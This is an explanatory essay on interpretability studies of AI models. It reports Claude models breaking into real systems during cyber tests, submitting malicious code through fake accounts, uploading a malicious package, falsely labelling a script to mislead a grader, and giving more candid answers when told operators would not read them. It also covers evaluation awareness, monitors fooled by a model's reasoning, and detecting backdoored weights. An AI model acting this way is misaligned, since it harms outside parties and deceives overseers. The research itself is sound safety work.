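Investigators usually start with the model's chain of thought. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In its reasoning, Claude regularly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic said at the time that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

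A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer, as Sonnet 4's did in most of the loan decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. It can also describe a method the model did not use, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1. Models have also become better at solving problems without writing out the steps, so the text now covers less of the work. This improvement was one of Lindsey's reasons for changing Anthropic's research priorities.

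Questioning the model has similar problems. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question came with a promise that the operators would not read the reply. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it then said there was no risk. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

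A monitor that reads only text can make the same mistake as a person. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after the fact. They would have missed this incident because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that its environment was simulated. Anthropic's investigators still trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than activation readings, because researchers have more experience interpreting text.

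### Why Claude answered in Russian

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short written description. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" probably wasn't the cause, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian, even though the user wrote in English.

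The researchers then counted references to languages in the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. References to the language the model later switched to appeared well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The references to foreign languages were therefore not just random.

A model would be unlikely to guess a user's native language unless training had rewarded such guesses. Suppose someone translated a Russian prompt into English for a training example but left the reply in Russian. Detecting traces of Russian in the English prompt would help the model predict that reply. With enough such examples, it would learn to detect these traces and answer in the language they suggest. The researchers suspected this translation mistake and later found training data that matched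 it.

The training data provided the strongest evidence for the conclusion, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA was right. The champagne test only showed that one word was not the trigger, and the counts depended on the NLA, whose reliability was in doubt. An investigator might have thought to search for English prompts with foreign-language replies without reading any activations, since the model was producing such replies. The NLA narrowed the search by pointing to the user's supposed native language, which suggested a translation error. An even stronger test would be to train a copy of the model without the faulty examples and see whether it stops switching languages.

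### When Claude ignored its tool

The same audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool results. In one example, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had instructions to report results accurately.

From the transcript alone, the model could have been lying about what the tool returned. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then gone back to it. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence of where the 491 came from.

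It is harder to say whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead the user. That inference assumes the NLA would have picked up an earlier plan, but in the same paper it missed something more obvious. In one safety test, the model wrote that it might be in a test, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention this.

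Activations also supplied the only evidence of a motive in a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The label is visibly false from the script alone. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about how a grader would mark its work and treated the label as a way to mislead that grader, but nothing it wrote mentioned a grader.

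### Detecting that a model recognises a test

A test is uninformative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Developers therefore look for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents, in words or only internally, that it is being tested.

One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a reason to blackmail an engineer called Kyle, who plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. The NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

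To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts showed test awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

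Nobody can observe what a model believes, so these figures can't be checked directly. The researchers instead tested whether the measure rose and fell when it should. It was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test, and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more natural, such as by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure then fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

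Each check leaves some doubt. Tests and real conversations are worded differently, and an NLA can partly recover the wording from an activation. Steering shows that the NLA can detect the concept of a test when researchers add it, but the model might represent that concept without representing that it is in a test. The researchers use the measure only to compare conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model represents itself as being in a test 20% of the time, and the rate would change if they sampled more tokens.

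Other experiments suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic's team did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in some of the tests it had otherwise passed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result with the Jacobian lens, which lists words an activation makes the model more likely to say. In some safety tests, the words included "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

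These results suggest that the models' good behaviour depended partly on the representations the researchers removed. They don't establish how the models would treat real users, because removing a model's representation of fiction doesn't necessarily make it represent its situation as real. The objection to the Sonnet experiment, that the edit itself may cause misbehaviour, applies here too. Researchers could check by making the same edit during ordinary conversations, where there is no test to recognise. If misbehaviour rose there too, the edit would not be revealing how the model acts when it represents its situation as real.

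### The cybertesting incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise and deliberately left the models' internet access on. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

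During the exercise, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have attacked the maintainer because it took that person for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, relying on Mythos 5's written reasoning, its answers to questions, and replays with altered information.

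On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers produced a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet, and let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four statements added, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was left to continue the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

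These replays are strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. Poor reasoning ability is also an unlikely explanation, because less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and all the invalid arguments the researchers recorded favoured that conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 cited the project's CLAUDE.md file as evidence in 90% of its answers, although human programmers who use Claude often have one. The attack was not an isolated event either, since Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 60% of runs across 100 other simulated scenarios.

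Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. Mythos 5's alignment training may also have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. The researchers lacked the information about its training needed to test either explanation.

In the same 100 scenarios, the newer Claude models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. They were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test. Reading the models'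 activations could help distinguish these explanations. If suppressing the newer models' evaluation awareness made them attack more often, that would support the institute's concern, provided the edit did not cause attacks by itself.

### What activations added

The most detailed internal evidence about Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's September assessment of an earlier incident. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considers this incident about as serious as the later one. Throughout the incident, the model's reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

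Replays again provided the clearest findings. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output on its own, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for about 1%. It could recognise the evidence but seldom did so during the task. In replays from just before the model committed to the upload, the researchers gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45%, about the same share as without the stronger evidence.

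The model did respond to clear statements. Telling it in one line that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent actions outweigh earlier instructions. This effect might also explain why the model kept attacking in the institute's replays, which put the new information in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns.

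Similar replays led to a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed how often the model acted against the company (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

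Anthropic read Mythos 5's activations to find out whether it had doubts it did not write down. One tool, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. In 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless, the descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing".

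Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive but says it weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It adds that, in the last result, the NLA may simply have described the text Mythos 5 was writing, which was an argument for continuing. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description said that "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which could mean that the page belonged to the actual payments company or only that it worked. Researchers could run the same NLA on exercises that are known to be simulated. If it described things as "real" just as often there, the 19% would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

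The assessment does include a comparison for another Claude model, an unreleased one that had also broken into real systems. In 225 answers, this model said it would not act against a real target, but in 210 of those it continued its task, and 10 of the 210 showed signs of rationalisation. The researchers found no reliable signs of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. But if they had only the other 15 answers to compare, a signal this rare would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance. Those answers also contained no argument for continuing, so the comparison can't rule out the innocent explanation.

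Anthropic then searched the models' training for a cause, as it had in the language-switching case, but found no definitive cause like the untranslated replies in that case. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment training did reduce biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic can therefore describe how Mythos 5 tends to reason and what makes it stop, but it cannot explain where the tendency came from.

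### The difficulty of explaining one event

A single run can mislead investigators. The unreleased model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the episode from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The name did matter, since the rate fell to zero when the researchers substituted a fictitious company. Still, someone who read only the original transcript might wrongly conclude that the model usually stops once it knows a target is real.

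Investigators also know how the episode ended before they read any activations, and this can affect which tokens and words they examine. If an NLA falsely mentions a hidden motive once in every 1,000 descriptions, a 5,000-token transcript will produce about five false mentions. Anthropic reduced this risk by counting an answer only if signs of rationalisation appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five readings. Repetition removes random errors, but not errors that the NLA makes every time it sees a certain kind of text. To catch those errors, researchers need to decide what they expect to find and then look for it in new transcripts.

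Most of the internal evidence also comes from the company that built the model. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. It has since acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has published the PyPI transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, with access to other transcripts and staff. Members of the public can check Anthropic's interpretation of the published transcript, but they can't repeat the activation readings without Mythos 5's weights.

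Researchers can name internal states in ways that go beyond what they measured. The Jacobian-lens paper describes "panic" as an emotional reaction that appeared inside a model during safety tests. The lens showed only that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say "panic". The model might have been representing an alarming situation, or the feelings of a person in the scenario. To show that the state works like panic, researchers would have to strengthen it in unrelated tasks, where nothing in the text is frightening, and find that the model makes hastier or more reckless decisions.

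## Can AI systems explain a network by reading its weights?

At one weight per second without a break, a person would need almost 32,000 years to read a model with a trillion weights. A full account of such a model therefore requires machines to do most of the work, which is why Cammarata expects AI agents to run the experiments. Even methods that give only a partial account produce more output than people can check. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the Jacobian lens produces more text about a model's internals than the model itself writes.

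In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe individual neurons in GPT-2 XL from passages that activated them. Most of the descriptions poorly predicted when the neurons would activate on other text.

### Reading, repairing and writing networks

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit a network's weights directly. In one test, they put all 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network into a prompt and asked which game it played. Without tools, Astra named the right game for all four networks they tried. In another test, they gave Astra the weights of a network that never got a simulated car over a barrier, along with a recording of one failure. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, which raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

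In the result that attracted the most attention, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, called the report misleading because it presents these results as one ability. Honnibal sorted the experiments by what Astra was allowed to use:

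| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra had besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Nothing | 3 of 3 |
| Repair the car controller | 172,000 | One recorded failure | 0% to 100% |
| Identify a text model's language and copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick out a sycophantic Gemma 3 model | 270 million | Python | Failed |
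| The same task | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Gemma 3 at maths | 270 million | Python and 50 test runs | Failed |
| Improve Qwen at maths | 800 million | Python and 50 test runs | 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra therefore worked directly from the raw numbers only on networks thousands of times smaller than Qwen. For every language model, it wrote programs to analyse the weights, as a human engineer would.

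That work is still useful. Astra found the copying heads by multiplying weight matrices together, a method from Elhage and colleagues that nobody had mentioned to it. Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, described Astra as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". Maier (*Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) notes that some of the claims rest on only three or four correct answers, but credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs for others to check.

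### What the Qwen edit changed

Before the edit, Qwen repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the problems. The edit reduced this to 33.1%, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The share of problems lost to loops fell by 60 percentage points and the score rose by 40, so the score could have risen that much without Qwen getting better at mathematics. With its long "thinking" mode off, as it is by default, the unedited model scored 44–52% in an independent test. Gemma 3, which rarely loops, scored 6.8% before the edit and at most 7.7% after.

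Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, worked out what the edit does. The prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra confirmed it by reading Qwen's answers, then wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition and used them to find a direction v associated with looping. It then changed the matrices through which some MLPs write to the residual stream. An edit of this kind adds vsᵀ to a matrix W, so for any input x the output becomes

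(W + vsᵀ)x = Wx + (s·x)v

The second term pushes the activations along v with a strength, s·x, that depends on the input. This is steering built into the weights, and it has the same rank-one form as a ROME edit. Wang and colleagues improved the result further by training s.

*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. When a commenter complained that this undersold the work, Goedecke replied that the work was very impressive but unsurprising from a model that could already solve hard math problems.

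### What the models read from raw numbers

Goedecke also thinks the games were easy to identify. Each network sees a 10-by-10 grid through five channels, which the prompt labelled with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". That makes 500 inputs, each with 32 weights into the first layer, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a known square and a known kind of object. For each square and channel, Goedecke calculated

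strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

and plotted the results as a heatmap. In Breakout, the "agent" channel is strongest along the bottom row, where the paddle moves, and the Pac-Man plot shows the maze. Goedecke expects most people to recognise at least three of the four games from these pictures, though one reader disagreed.

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the test three times for each network. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 runs, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. Both models must have used the weights, then, but the result doesn't show how much of the network they understood.

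To find out, the researchers trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed what the actions did. In Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to a hole and hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra located all nine holes and named the game in every run, but wrongly said the agent collected moles by stepping on them. In an earlier version, the network had learned to use only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. In another game, a spaceship shoots at an asteroid falling towards it. Astra described the layout correctly but never identified that the ship was firing, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

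A single success can also make a model seem more reliable at reading weights than it is. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) showed that a much smaller open model could identify a game from a network's weights. But over 132 runs, Goworek and colleagues found that this model was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% when the weights were shuffled.

A network's shape can also reveal its training data. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, but no tools or class names. Opus recognised two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with at least 90% confidence. But 32-by-32-pixel inputs and ten outputs suggest CIFAR-10 even without the weights. Opus also answered CIFAR-10 for all three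 networks of that shape trained on pictures of fast food.

Ahmed then moved CIFAR-10's vehicle classes to different outputs, which changed neither the network's accuracy nor the patterns in its weights. Opus used the weights to correctly find the group at its new position, but it named the outputs from memory in the dataset's standard order, so it mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. Its interpretations of all nine pairs of classes were wrong.

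The result was worse for a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus's answer, given with 70% confidence, was that the network had been trained on animal photographs. Opus identified a feature that responded to green and made one output more likely, but labelled that output "frog" when the correct label was "trees".

Shape alone does not explain Opus's descriptions, since it described networks of the same shape trained on Japanese characters as reading greyscale strokes. Opus also did some accurate arithmetic. Certain stored statistics start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each training step, so Opus inferred from values near 0.729, which is 0.9³, that one network had stopped training after about three steps. Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too hard for any reader.

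The most complete explanation in these studies is of a network that Astra wrote. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for the weights of a network to play Breakout, then asked Opus 5.5 and a separate copy of Astra to translate them into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Both models also found that two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

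However, this network was a short program written as weights, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Training usually produces a network in which nearly every weight matters a little, often for a task that nobody can write a short program for. When the researchers asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, it averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit and 97% for a trained network. A model that can translate the kind of network it writes back into code may not be able to do the same for a trained one.

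### Whether weights help an auditor who can run queries

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated reading weights from computing. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated stroke patients and planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as risk rising once a laboratory value passed 6. Astra had to write a formula that imitated the network. Astra succeeded if its formula included the planted relationship in the right direction and with at least half its true strength.

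| Weights in the network | Weights, no tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra could read very small networks without help. When the researchers reordered the neurons of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half the neurons, every weight changed but the networks computed the same thing, and Astra found the same relationships. On larger networks, it wrote that it couldn't do the arithmetic and used a rough approximation. With a calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, including those on two other sizes of network. Access to the weights gave Astra no measurable advantage over only being able to enter invented patients and see the predictions.

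In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang repeated the query-only audit with models trained on data from real patients. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, added eight clean ones, and had Astra audit each model three times. Astra found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, while a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks. Its formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in these networks' predictions with the weights, compared with 94.7% without them.

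Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check against the model, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the program did not find in the model.

These results may not carry over to language models. The clinical models had at most 25 inputs, so a few thousand well-chosen queries can reveal most of what they do. In a language model, queries are very unlikely to find a trigger that is one particular sequence of five tokens, and reading the weights could help most in such cases.

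### Tests on language models

Goworek and colleagues trained a language model with 190 million weights to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. They gave Astra the weights of this model and of a clean one as text, told it that one of the two was poisoned, and did not let it run any code. Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time.

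They also tested adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model. Astra identified the adapter trained to lie or run a scam in 23 of 32 comparisons, although these involved only four adapters. When the malicious adapter misbehaved only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance. It never found a trigger or described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter did. In the 10 successful runs, its clue was that some rarely used tokens had been trained in only one of the two models. Astra interpreted these tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish.

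Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested a wider range of skills with 42 tasks on networks of up to 7 billion weights. Their software limits how often an agent can run the network, blocks training, and scrambles the positions of weights so that memorised locations are useless. Each task has a score between 0 and 1:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computing used)

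The last two terms measure how much of its budget the agent used. A repair that achieves 60% of the possible gain but lowers other abilities by 10% scores at most 0.48.

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
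| Compressing networks without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Both models read and wrote small networks well. No agent repaired a language model nearly as well as gradient fitting did. Random guessing would score about 0.5 at recognising impossible edits. GPT-6.1-sol's repair score leaves out four tasks about reasoning loops like Qwen's, on which Opus scored above zero three times. All the scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to runs that their software flagged for possible cheating and had not yet reviewed those runs.

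### From a better score to an explanation

Astra's edit raised Qwen's score, but an editor can find a change that works by trial and error, without knowing why it works. ROME's edits also succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified. If Astra understood its edit, it should have been able to predict, without testing, that the same approach would do little for a model that rarely loops. The same check would apply to a model that edits its own weights, as in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026).

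An AI system's explanation of a network needs the same checks as a person's. AI systems can produce far more explanations than people can review, so it helps to have them state each claim in a form a program can test, as Liu and Yang did. Goworek and colleagues argue that agents can be useful for this kind of repetitive work without being better than people. But more automated effort doesn't always bring much progress, as happened with the AI research agent in the *Pando* study.

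These limits may not last long. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5 (July 2026) got 28 of 29 reading tasks right.

A convincing demonstration would use an ordinarily trained language model with billions of weights and a hidden trigger that queries are very unlikely to reveal. One group of AI analysts would get the weights and be able to run code, while another would have the same computing budget but could only query the model. Both groups would also examine clean models, without being told which models were clean. The analysts with weights would have to name the trigger, describe what it does and identify the components responsible before anyone tested their answer. If they succeeded on many such models, rarely reported triggers in clean ones, and could disable the behaviour without damaging anything else,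 that would be strong evidence that AI systems can explain part of a large network from its weights.
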